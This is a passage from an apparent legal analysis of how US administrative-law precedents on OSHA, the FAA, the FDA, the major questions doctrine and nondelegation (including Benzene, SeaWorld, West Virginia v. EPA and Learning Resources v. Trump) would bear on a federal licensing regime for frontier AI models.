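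Stevens also worried about how much power OSHA would gain. Scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected causes of cancer. Under OSHA's reading, the agency could impose enormous costs for each of them with little or no visible benefit. He would not assume that Congress had granted such power without a clear mandate, and he suggested that such a sweeping grant might be unconstitutional.

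The plurality left OSHA considerable room to regulate under uncertainty, without calculating an exact probability of harm or waiting for deaths. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer would plainly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The Act let OSHA rely on the "best available evidence", and courts would allow it some leeway where the science was unsettled. OSHA could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, to learn whether it had set the limit too high. In the Cotton Dust case a year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld another exposure standard without requiring OSHA to weigh its costs against its benefits. OSHA therefore lost the benzene limit because it had not made the required finding about risk, although the limit's cost made the justices more suspicious.

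An AI agency would repeat OSHA's mistake if it presumed that every model above a certain size was dangerous and demanded whatever precautions developers could afford. It could build a better record by starting with tests that show what the models can do and explaining how those abilities could lead to serious harm. The agency might struggle to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, but the Benzene plurality did not require one. By analogy with the medical tests, the agency could also require reports on less capable models to check whether its threshold was set correctly.

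A licensing statute could change who bears the burden of proof. Justice Stevens noted that whoever proposes a rule ordinarily bears it, and that Congress had sometimes shifted it for toxic substances. In *Siegel*, the D.C. Circuit assumed that a license applicant must prove its plant is secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". An AI developer applying for a license would probably have to prove something similar. The agency would still need to justify any general rule about what counts as enough proof.

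### The general duty clause and SeaWorld

For dangers that no OSHA standard covers, the 1970 Act has a general duty clause. Employers must keep their workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. OSHA enforces the clause by citing an employer, usually after an inspection or accident, and must prove that

- something in the workplace presented a hazard;
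- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
- it caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible measure would eliminate or materially reduce it.

In February 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum pulled trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. The agency proposed that trainers in shows work behind barriers or at a distance from the whales. SeaWorld argued that it already controlled the danger by training its whales and staff, and that a risk inherent in a business cannot be a "recognized hazard".

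In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation 2–1. Much of the evidence came from SeaWorld. Its incident reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, its managers had repeatedly urged caution, and it had special rules for Tilikum, who had killed a trainer in 1991. The majority thought the remedy was clearly feasible because SeaWorld had adopted similar precautions after Brancheau's death. The shows had continued, so the precautions did not change the essential nature of the business.

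SeaWorld relied on an earlier case against Pelron, a chemical manufacturer. In that case, the government had defined the hazard as the "possibility" that a dangerous gas would accumulate, which the company could rule out only by closing its plant. The majority held that SeaWorld's case was different because SeaWorld could prevent the danger to its trainers and stay open.

Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He pointed out that football, stock car racing and many other spectacles are dangerous, and that participants often choose them knowing the risks. He thought the important issue was who decides when such risks are too high. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*, he argued that the clause does not cover hazards arising from normal activities intrinsic to professional, athletic or entertainment occupations. He saw no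 rational way to regulate whale shows but not football, and he drew on a Supreme Court decision about tobacco to argue that Congress could not have intended OSHA to regulate sports.

The majority answered that SeaWorld had not raised the comparison with football before the agency. It added that OSHA regulates logging, roofing and firefighting, whose normal activities are also dangerous. The second point seems a strong argument against a general exemption for inherent risks, but it is weaker against a narrower exemption for sports and shows, where the danger may be part of what people pay to see. SeaWorld denied that this was true of its own shows.

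OSHA has since moved toward the dissent. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposed to stop enforcing the clause against known hazards that cannot be separated from "the core nature" of a performance or of professional work. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal. If OSHA finalizes it, the duty will become narrower in practice without any change to the statute. A later administration could try to widen the duty again, and a court would not have to accept either reading.

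AI developers publish plenty of the kind of evidence that hurt SeaWorld's case, including policies that name the dangerous abilities they test for, the test results, and the safeguards they use. An agency could use these documents to show that a developer recognized a hazard and that a remedy was feasible, especially if the developer already used that remedy for another model. If it did, developers might write less candidly.

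A developer could borrow from the dissent and argue that some danger is intrinsic to the product. For example, a model that is good at writing software will also be good at finding weaknesses in it. The majority's approach would still let the agency require access controls or monitoring if these left the developer with a useful product to sell. But if the agency defined the hazard as the mere possibility of misuse, which only withdrawing the model could remove, the developer would have an argument much like Pelron's.

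### Minimum standards for aircraft

The main aviation safety provision, 49 U.S.C. § 44701, directs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by setting "minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for aircraft design, construction and performance, among other things. Unlike the general duty clause, it states the safety goal and the rulemaking power in the same sentence.

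The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves a manufacturer to build copies. Mark and Scher see this as a useful template for controlling when developers may train a frontier model, release its weights or offer access to it online. The analogy is weaker for production, because copying a model's weights does not introduce the faults that building another aircraft can.

In 1959 the FAA barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, using its power under the 1958 aviation law to set rules and minimum standards for safety. The pilots' union wanted individual medical assessments instead, but in *Air Line Pilots Association v. Quesada* (1960) the Second Circuit refused to block the rule. The FAA had evidence that the risk of sudden incapacity rises with age and that doctors could not reliably predict which pilots it would affect. The judges would not substitute their own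 view for the agency's. Congress raised the age limit to 65 in 2007.

An AI agency might want a similar cutoff, based for example on the computing power used to train a model. It would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. *Quesada* suggests that a court may tolerate these errors if the agency can show that the measure is related to danger and that case-by-case assessment is unreliable. Unreliability would be hard to prove if the agency also relied on individual tests to decide which models to approve.

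*The consequences of Loper Bright*, a chart from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the FAA can still issue safety standards, but that a court would now decide what terms such as "minimum standard" mean and could probably reject a rule that did not fit that meaning. This is plausible for a term like "aircraft" but less convincing for "required in the interest of safety", which looks like the flexible wording that *Loper Bright* treats as a delegation. The chart reaches the same conclusion about a law telling the government to "define the dependents" whom health insurance must cover, although *Loper Bright* gives an instruction to define a term as an example of delegation.

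### How Congress defined proof for drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the most detailed approval requirements of any safety agency, and it derived them from more than the words "safe" and "effective." The federal drug law of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including clinical investigations.

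The FDA then issued regulations on what makes a study well controlled, including comparison groups and ways to reduce bias. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court approved this approach and held that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if the manufacturer had no study that came close to meeting the regulations. The Court found that Congress had wanted controlled studies in place of doctors' impressions, and that the regulations expressed established scientific principles. It still gave Hynson a hearing because the company had submitted enough evidence to deserve one.

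For decades the FDA generally expected at least two such studies. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one could be enough if other evidence supported it. The trial requirements therefore come from repeated exchanges between the FDA and Congress, so they only weakly support the idea that an agency could derive an equally detailed testing program from the phrase "reasonable measures" alone.

A frontier AI statute could follow the 1962 law by defining the evidence that a developer must submit. But drug regulators could draw on accepted methods for running a trial, while researchers still disagree about how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. Congress might therefore ask only for "adequate evaluations", which would leave the agency to decide much of what evidence to require.

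Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the FDA's drug approval process deeply flawed and unsuitable for AI. But he argues that a process set up by Congress would at least require officials to publish their reasons, tie decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. He found none of these protections when the government held back Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

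### What would carry over to frontier AI

The laws on reactors, aircraft and drugs favor the agency in several ways. Companies need approval before they operate or sell, Congress chose one expert agency to give it, and the hazard is fairly clear (a release of radiation, a crash or a harmful drug). In the Benzene case, OSHA had the expertise but no licensing system and no limited industry to regulate, and its policy would have let it act without finding a significant risk. In 2022, the Supreme Court also blocked OSHA's rule, issued under the same statute, requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19.

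A frontier AI licensing law would require approval and apply to a limited industry. If it created a new agency, that agency would have no long record to rely on. This would matter less under *Power Reactor*, where the Court gave particular weight to the reading of officials who were putting a new law into effect. But the Court also relied on a congressional committee with a special duty to watch over the atomic energy industry. Congress would have to set up something similar for AI before its failure to object to the agency's reading could carry as much weight.

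The hazard is the weakest part of the comparison. "Catastrophic risk" from a general-purpose model could include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so an agency could use it to justify conditions on almost anything a developer does. The harm may also depend on people the developer has never met. In *SeaWorld*, the majority stressed that the park controlled trainers' contact with the whales, unlike an apartment manager who could not prevent violence by residents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The agency's strongest case would therefore be for conditions that apply before publication.

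The end of *Chevron* affects some of these precedents more than others. *SeaWorld* is the most open to challenge, because the court said it would defer to the Labor Department's reasonable interpretations of the Act. The findings about what SeaWorld knew would probably stand today, since courts still defer to agencies on facts. But whether an inherent risk can be a "recognized hazard" is at least partly a question of law, and a judge would now decide that part independently.

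In *Power Reactor*, the Court also gave weight to the agency's view, but it relied on the agency's early and consistent practice, which courts may still consider under *Skidmore*. In *Siegel*, the court referred to powers that Congress had delegated and examined the Act's purposes for itself. It also called the Act virtually unique, so it is risky to assume that a court would read an AI statute as generously.

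The Benzene case and *Union of Concerned Scientists* did not depend on deference, so *Loper Bright* does little to weaken either precedent. The agencies lost both cases, but *Union of Concerned Scientists*, decided in 1987, also gives the clearest support for strict license conditions. All three judges agreed that section 161 allowed the NRC to demand more than adequate protection. An AI agency could make the same argument only if Congress gave it a similar power beyond the basic safety standard.

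## When a new obligation needs clear authorization from Congress

After *Loper Bright*, an agency's best argument under a vaguely worded safety statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency. But under the major questions doctrine, a general delegation will not support a claim to a sufficiently large and surprising power, even when the statute's words could cover it. The audit condition is probably too ordinary to raise this problem. A ban on publishing model weights, or a cap on the computing power each developer may use, might well raise it.

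The leading statement of the doctrine, from the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), has two steps. A judge first decides whether the case is "extraordinary", based on the history and breadth of the power the agency claims and its economic and political significance. The judge ordinarily looks for the best reading of the statute, but in an extraordinary case a merely plausible reading is not enough, and the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization".

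### What makes a case extraordinary

An agency's discovery of a new power in an old statute is one warning sign. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco after disavowing it throughout the agency's history. The drug law covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine arguably fits. The FDA's reading would have let it ban cigarettes. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had not delegated so much power so cryptically. Congress expressly gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

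OSHA's pandemic rule failed partly for the same reason. The agency relied on its authority to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" when it required 84 million Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccine or take weekly tests. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court found it telling that OSHA had never adopted such a measure in its half century.

Judges are also suspicious of a new reading that would change what kind of regulator the agency is. The Clean Air Act requires permits for factories and other sources that could emit 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant". Sources emit far more greenhouse gases than conventional pollutants, so when the EPA decided that these gases counted, the permit system would have covered hotels, office buildings and large shops. The EPA had warned of an "unprecedented expansion" of its authority. It tried to limit the effect by raising the threshold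 for greenhouse gases, at first to as much as 100,000 tons.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirement, because reading the law that way would have given the EPA power over millions of small sources. But the Court let the EPA impose greenhouse-gas controls on large plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from stationary sources, and the sources the EPA had hoped to add produced about 3%.

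The EPA lost more completely in *West Virginia*, over its 2015 rule, the Clean Power Plan. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Until then the EPA had always chosen equipment or methods that made a plant run more cleanly. This time its "system" was mostly a shift in electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The EPA projected that coal could supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. Coal plants could not meet the limit by installing equipment, so their owners would have to produce less, invest in cleaner generation or buy credits. The Supreme Court called this a "transformative expansion" of the EPA's authority. The agency had based the rule on a gap-filling provision that it had used only a handful of times since 1970, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact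 a similar program.

The Supreme Court also considers how much money is at stake. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions nationwide under a power to take measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. When the Court blocked the ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), it put the economic impact at nearly $50 billion. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it rejected the education secretary's claim that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid provisions let him cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Clean Power Plan would have cost billions of dollars to comply with and, according to a government forecast, would have reduced economic output by at least $1 trillion by 2040.

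### What counts as clear authorization

Congress does not have to name the exact measure. Justice Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the earlier cases when he dissented in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs:

- whether the agency is using an old statute in a way that nobody would have expected when Congress passed it;
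- how the agency has read the statute in the past;
- whether the measure fits the agency's mission and expertise;
- whether the agency relies on cryptic wording or a minor provision.

Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, considers these useful clues but not a complete checklist. In his view, an agency acting squarely within its expertise can still lose because its claim is new.

*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is an example of an agency passing the test. On the day it blocked OSHA's rule, the Supreme Court let the health secretary require COVID-19 vaccination for millions of healthcare workers. The statute gave him a general power to set safety requirements for facilities that take federal health funding, but did not mention vaccines. The majority thought the measure fit the secretary's role, emphasizing that states commonly required vaccines for these workers and that the federal government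 regularly required facilities to take other safety precautions. The dissenters objected that the federal government had not traditionally required healthcare workers to be vaccinated.

### The tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared national emergency. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to law professor Ronald Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

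Chief Justice Roberts spoke for all six on what the statute means. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. When Congress lets the president impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and limits how large the tariffs can be, how long they can last or how they are imposed. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

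Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, so the law firm Dorsey describes that part as non-precedential. Roberts noted that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost 50 years, and that the government expected the tariffs to cut deficits by $4 trillion and support trade agreements worth $15 trillion. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes. He also rejected one for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

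Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. She counted 99 combinations of the nine verbs and 11 objects in the act's list of powers, and found that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. Jackson added that the 1941 and 1977 committee reports describe a power to control or freeze foreign property and do not suggest a power to tax.

Gorsuch based the doctrine on the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. He compared executive officials to agents, and courts have long required agents to show clear authority for any unusual act. In 1786, for example, an English court held that a company of knife-makers could not seize a member's poorly made forks because Parliament had not expressly given it that power. He also argued that a mistake in the president's favor is hard to correct because the president can veto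 a bill that would take the power back.

Barrett treats the doctrine as part of ordinary reading, which uses context and common sense to work out what words mean. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. A two-day trip to an amusement park would be fun, but few people would think the parent had authorized it. Barrett did not require explicit permission, however. As Cole Troutner notes in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), she thought a history of such trips or an unusually large budget might be enough. Gorsuch replied that the trip seems unauthorized only because people already expect agents to get clear permission for extraordinary things.

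Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, gave two reasons for upholding the tariffs. First, he thought the authorization was clear. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under an earlier statute whose words Congress reused two years after the ruling. Second, he argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all, because Congress usually wants the president to have flexibility there. Gorsuch would accept a narrower exception for subjects on which the president has his own constitutional power. The majority did not define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so the decision settles little about non-tariff controls on AI under the same act.

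### Which propositions have five votes

The justices' opinions in *Learning Resources* give the following count.

| Proposition | Support |
|---|---|
| The emergency act does not authorize tariffs | Six: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson |
| The major questions doctrine counts against the tariffs | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| Outside foreign affairs, executive actions of major significance can require clear congressional authorization | Six: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |
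| Clear authorization does not require particular "magic words" | At least five: Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |
| The doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs statutes | Three: Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |

The votes on what triggers the major questions doctrine are harder to count. Max Sarinsky, a lawyer who co-wrote a brief in the case, tallies them in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He finds at least five votes, and probably six, for the view that an action triggers the doctrine only if it is unheralded, transformative and highly significant. This would exclude an approach Gorsuch took in 2022, under which billions of dollars in private costs could be enough. Sarinsky points out that $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

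Sarinsky's count depends on inference. Roberts discussed all three features without stating that each is necessary, and Kagan's group does not accept the doctrine. Kavanaugh treats significance as the usual trigger and considers novelty at the second step. But Sarinsky is probably right about the practical effect. A challenger who needs the doctrine to win but can show only that an action is expensive would have to persuade five of the six justices who accept it.

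Sarinsky also finds at least five votes, and plausibly eight, for treating the doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best reading. Eight seems too many, because Kavanaugh described the doctrine as distinct from routine interpretation and wrote that it matters only when the government would otherwise win. Without the three dissenters in the tariff case, the count reaches five only if Roberts agrees with Barrett. Roberts quoted her *Nebraska* opinion several times in that case, but in *West Virginia* he had insisted that the doctrine was a distinct approach.

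Commentators differ on what the split means for the doctrine. Levin expects the doctrine to matter less than before and calls Barrett's support "nominal at best". Troutner finds a different account of the doctrine in each of the seven opinions and reports that lower-court judges have already begun choosing among them. One Ninth Circuit judge appears to require a clear statement.

### An old statute used to license AI

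If an agency decided that a product-safety law from the 1970s required a license for every release of a frontier model, a court would probably find this extraordinary under any of the justices' tests. The agency would be applying the law to a technology its drafters did not have in mind. Its role would also change from removing faulty goods from sale to deciding whether a general-purpose technology may be sold at all. Delayed releases could easily cost billions of dollars.

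The agency would then struggle to show clear authorization. Its case would be weaker if it had never claimed such a power before. Challengers might also cite the licensing disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, though the disclaimer would add little because it does not interpret any other law. Congress's failure to pass an AI licensing bill would help the challengers somewhat. But several AI bills are recent and still pending, so this failure is weaker evidence than in *West Virginia*, where Congress had repeatedly rejected similar programs.

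The agency may do best to claim less authority. After *Utility Air*, adding a condition to a permit that a company already needs is much safer legally than extending the permit system to new companies. For instance, the FDA already reviews medical devices before sale, so requiring extra tests for a device that runs on a frontier model would be familiar work. Claiming that the model itself is a medical device because people ask it about their health would look more like the EPA requiring permits for hotels.

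### An unexpected duty under a new AI law

Suppose Congress passes an AI licensing law in 2027 that requires developers to take reasonable measures against catastrophic risk and lets a new agency define those measures by rule. A year later, the agency bars licensed developers from publishing their models' weights, although the law does not mention publishing weights.

Challengers would have a harder case here. The law is recent, and the agency has never disclaimed the power or left it unused for decades. AI safety is the agency's whole job, and the duty it relies on is at the center of the statute. Congress also made the biggest decision itself when it required licenses, so the agency can describe the ban as one safety requirement within a system that Congress created. *Biden v. Missouri* supports this argument, because the health secretary also used a general safety power to impose a new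 and unpopular requirement on facilities he already supervised.

The agency would benefit under either account of what triggers the doctrine. If an action must be unheralded and transformative, the doctrine might not apply to the ban. If significance is enough, the doctrine would apply, but the law's recent date and clear focus would help the agency at the second step.

An agency may still need clear authorization when its statute is new, though. The Occupational Safety and Health Act was eight years old when OSHA set its benzene limit, and controlling toxic chemicals was central to OSHA's mission, yet the plurality still required a clear mandate. Justices Kavanaugh and Gorsuch both cite the decision as part of the doctrine's history. An AI agency would invite the same demand if it treated any conceivable risk as a reason for any precaution.

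*West Virginia* suggests a way to separate legally risky license conditions from safer ones. The EPA clearly had authority to regulate pollution from power plants, but it lost because it went from making plants cleaner to deciding how much electricity should come from coal. An AI agency that requires tests, audits, secure storage or monitoring is asking developers to make their models safer. If it capped the industry's total computing power, it would instead be deciding how much AI the country produces, and no safeguard would let a developer exceed the cap. The ban on publishing weights falls between the two. It controls how a developer releases a model, but it would also put companies that only publish open models out of business.

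A broad licensing standard is also limited by its purpose. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the attorney general claimed that he could revoke the license of any doctor who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, even where state law allowed it. The statute let him revoke licenses that were "inconsistent with the public interest". The Supreme Court did not accept that Congress had given him such broad and unusual authority by implication. An agency that licenses AI would face a similar objection if it used a safety license to protect jobs or control the political content of a model's output.

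The law's drafting history could change the result. If Congress had considered a ban on publishing weights and removed it from the bill, challengers would have a much stronger argument. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court held it against the government that Congress had extended the eviction moratorium once and then failed to extend it again.

### Orders against a single company

Most of the leading cases involved rules or programs affecting millions of people or whole industries, and courts have not settled how the major questions doctrine applies when the government acts against one company. The government can argue that a single order rarely has vast economic or political significance. In an enforcement case, it can add that the judge is only deciding whether the defendant broke an existing law. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023), a federal fraud case against a cryptocurrency company,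 the judge rejected the company's major questions argument because he thought even the whole crypto industry was not important enough to trigger the doctrine. Frontier AI developers could make a stronger claim to importance.

One argument for applying the major questions doctrine to orders against single companies is that an agency could otherwise avoid it by imposing the same obligation on one company at a time. Under *West Virginia*, courts consider the breadth of the authority an agency asserts, which may be much wider than its first use. Gorsuch's historical examples in *Learning Resources* include two decisions that rejected orders against individual companies. One order required a manufacturer to reinstate workers who had broken the law, and the other restricted a candy maker's sales within a single state. Barrett considers the early cases he cites ordinary attempts to determine what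 Congress meant, so they offer only modest support for a separate doctrine.

Recent cases also suggest that the form of an action matters little to whether the doctrine applies. The tariffs were presidential orders, and neither Roberts nor Kavanaugh thought this put them outside the doctrine. In *Gonzales*, the attorney general threatened doctors' individual licenses. Troutner reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania has used the doctrine against the Trump administration's policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings. That policy was about enforcement, but it applied nationwide, so the ruling is weak evidence about an order that affects only one company.

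A court should probably look at the legal theory behind an order. The Commerce Department's June letter named only Anthropic, but a theory that export controls cover frontier models would reach every developer of one. If an agency instead fined a developer for ignoring a serious flaw that the developer's own tests had found, it would not need such a broad theory, and the major questions doctrine would be a weak defense. Because the June letter involved exports, three justices might exempt it from the doctrine as a matter of foreign affairs.

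### Does the doctrine override the best reading?

Kagan's main criticism is that the Supreme Court has used the major questions doctrine to override the best reading of statutes instead of looking for it. *Loper Bright* makes this criticism more serious because it requires judges to adopt a statute's single best meaning, so they need some justification for rejecting that meaning on the ground that Congress did not express it clearly enough. Kavanaugh thinks the doctrine matters only when the government would win under ordinary interpretation, which makes the problem worse.

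Gorsuch answers that courts require clear wording in many other areas, such as laws that apply retroactively or let people sue the government, and that Kagan has applied some of those rules. He regards *Chevron* as the real departure from tradition because it favored agencies whenever Congress had been unclear. He also accuses her group of reading the tariff statute much more strictly than the statutes on pollution and student loans. Levin finds this accusation unconvincing because judges often read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ.

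Barrett argues that the doctrine helps determine a statute's best reading and does not override it. In her view, a reasonable reader knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and so expects Congress to make the largest policy choices itself. She opposes adopting a worse reading to protect Congress, because if the Constitution allows Congress to give a power away, judges should not obstruct it.

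Her version is easier to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, but it does not explain all the earlier decisions. Gorsuch seems right that common sense alone would not have excluded nicotine from the drug law's broad definition. The tobacco dispute also shows the doctrine's appeal, because Congress eventually made the decision itself and wrote a law for the purpose. But the FDA had to wait nine years for that law, and a similar wait would be a serious problem for an agency regulating frontier AI.

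The disagreement could decide a case about the ban on publishing weights. Barrett might treat the law's purpose, its central safety duty and the agency's rulemaking power as enough context to support the ban. Gorsuch would be more likely to want words that specifically cover publishing weights.

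## How open-ended a safety duty may be, and who may apply it

A statute can clearly give an agency a power and still be unconstitutional. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its legislative power to anyone else. A developer that had lost every argument about what "reasonable measures" means could therefore still argue that the Constitution bars Congress from enacting such a vague duty.

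This argument almost never works. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground, both in 1935. One provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without telling him when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries.

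Challengers have done better recently with a related argument, that Congress gave government power to a private body. That argument could affect an AI licensing law that relied on third-party evaluators to test models or audit developers.

### The intelligible principle test

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law let the president adjust a tariff to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, and an importer objected that only Congress could set the rate. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had chosen the policy and laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow, leaving him only to calculate the rate.

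Later decisions accepted much looser instructions, such as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court applied the test to a health standard. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA had tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles, although it knew of no level at which either was harmless. It therefore had to decide how much harm to tolerate. An appeals court found nothing in the Act that determined how much, and gave the EPA a chance to adopt a narrower reading.

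The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the delegation. Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to specify how much of a harm is too much. He also rejected the appeals court's remedy, reasoning that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power, because choosing the limit would itself exercise the forbidden power. An AI agency therefore could not cure an unconstitutionally vague licensing law by publishing a careful definition of "unacceptable risk". A court could still read the law narrowly, as the plurality did in the Benzene case.

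The more power Congress grants an agency, the more guidance it must give. Scalia wrote that Congress need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store, but must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy. A frontier AI law could fall anywhere between these examples, because it might directly regulate only a few companies whose models are used across much of the economy.

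### What Consumers' Research decided

The Supreme Court returned to the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural healthcare providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, and the companies usually pass the cost on to customers. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that these payments were a tax and that Congress had to cap it.

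The Court upheld the scheme 6–3. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the FCC's authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the FCC had complied. The statute requires the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support the subsidies, and the Court read that word as both a floor and a ceiling. Other provisions guide the FCC on what to subsidize. For instance, it must consider whether a service is essential to education or public safety. The Court refused to require a numerical cap, partly because it had not required one in *Hampton*.

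Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought that a power this significant needed firmer limits. He also doubted the intelligible principle test itself and urged the Court to consider other guides from history and precedent (Howe and Shemtob, 2025, *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*). He took some comfort in what the majority had left undecided. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, two provisions on "advanced" and "additional" services remain open to challenge.

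Fewer justices now seem to favor a stricter test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four justices signaled support for reviving the doctrine. One of them, Chief Justice Roberts, joined Justice Kagan's opinion in 2025. Justice Kavanaugh also joined it, and wrote separately that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* had already eased many concerns about broad delegations. The Court later declined to hear a refrigerant company's appeal that, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, offered a chance to change or replace the test.

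But courts could still apply the test more strictly. An essay on the Notice & Comment blog points out that the three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* all emphasize that the guidance Congress gives should match the size of the power it delegates, and that a statute's words should be read in context. It suggests that lower courts may develop both ideas. A developer would have a better chance arguing that Congress gave too little guidance for so much power than asking a court to abandon the test.

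### The challenge to OSHA's safety standards

OSHA's power to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" workplace standards is a good comparison for a broad AI safety duty. Allstates, an Ohio contractor that had paid a $10,000 fine over a 2019 catwalk injury, sued to stop OSHA from enforcing these standards anywhere in the country. It argued that the phrase was the only real limit on OSHA's choices and was too weak to count as an intelligible principle.

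The Sixth Circuit rejected the challenge 2–1 in *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023). Judge Griffin reasoned that the Act confines OSHA to workplace safety, requires each standard to be linked to that goal, and gives at least as much guidance as other statutes the Supreme Court had upheld. Other courts had rejected similar challenges for about half a century.

Judge Nalbandian dissented. He read the precedents as requiring Congress either to identify a fact or situation that triggers the agency's action or to set standards that really guide its discretion. He thought OSHA's statute did neither, and that the lack of guidance was worse because the agency's authority reaches across the economy.

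The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Julie A. Su* in July 2024. Justice Gorsuch would have heard it. Justice Thomas dissented, suggesting that the delegation to OSHA might be the broadest to any agency in federal law. He noted that OSHA claims authority over everything from the design of lawnmowers to trainers' contact with whales at SeaWorld. He doubted that any judge would let Congress authorize the IRS to charge a person whatever tax it considered "appropriate".

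The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case left the Sixth Circuit's decision in place but does not mean that the Court agreed with it. The Texas International Produce Association challenged the same words in a December 2025 complaint, *Tex Intl Produce Assoc. v. OSHA* (2025), which quotes Thomas's dissent and the passage in *Whitman* about the national economy.

### Making "unacceptable risk" safer from challenge

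Suppose Congress requires licensed developers to prevent "unacceptable risk" from their models and lets an agency decide what is unacceptable. This law would directly cover far fewer companies than OSHA's, which helps the agency, but its wording would give less guidance. OSHA's statute at least ties each standard to workers' safety. "Unacceptable risk" does not specify the harm, the people at risk, or whether a model's benefits can make a danger acceptable.

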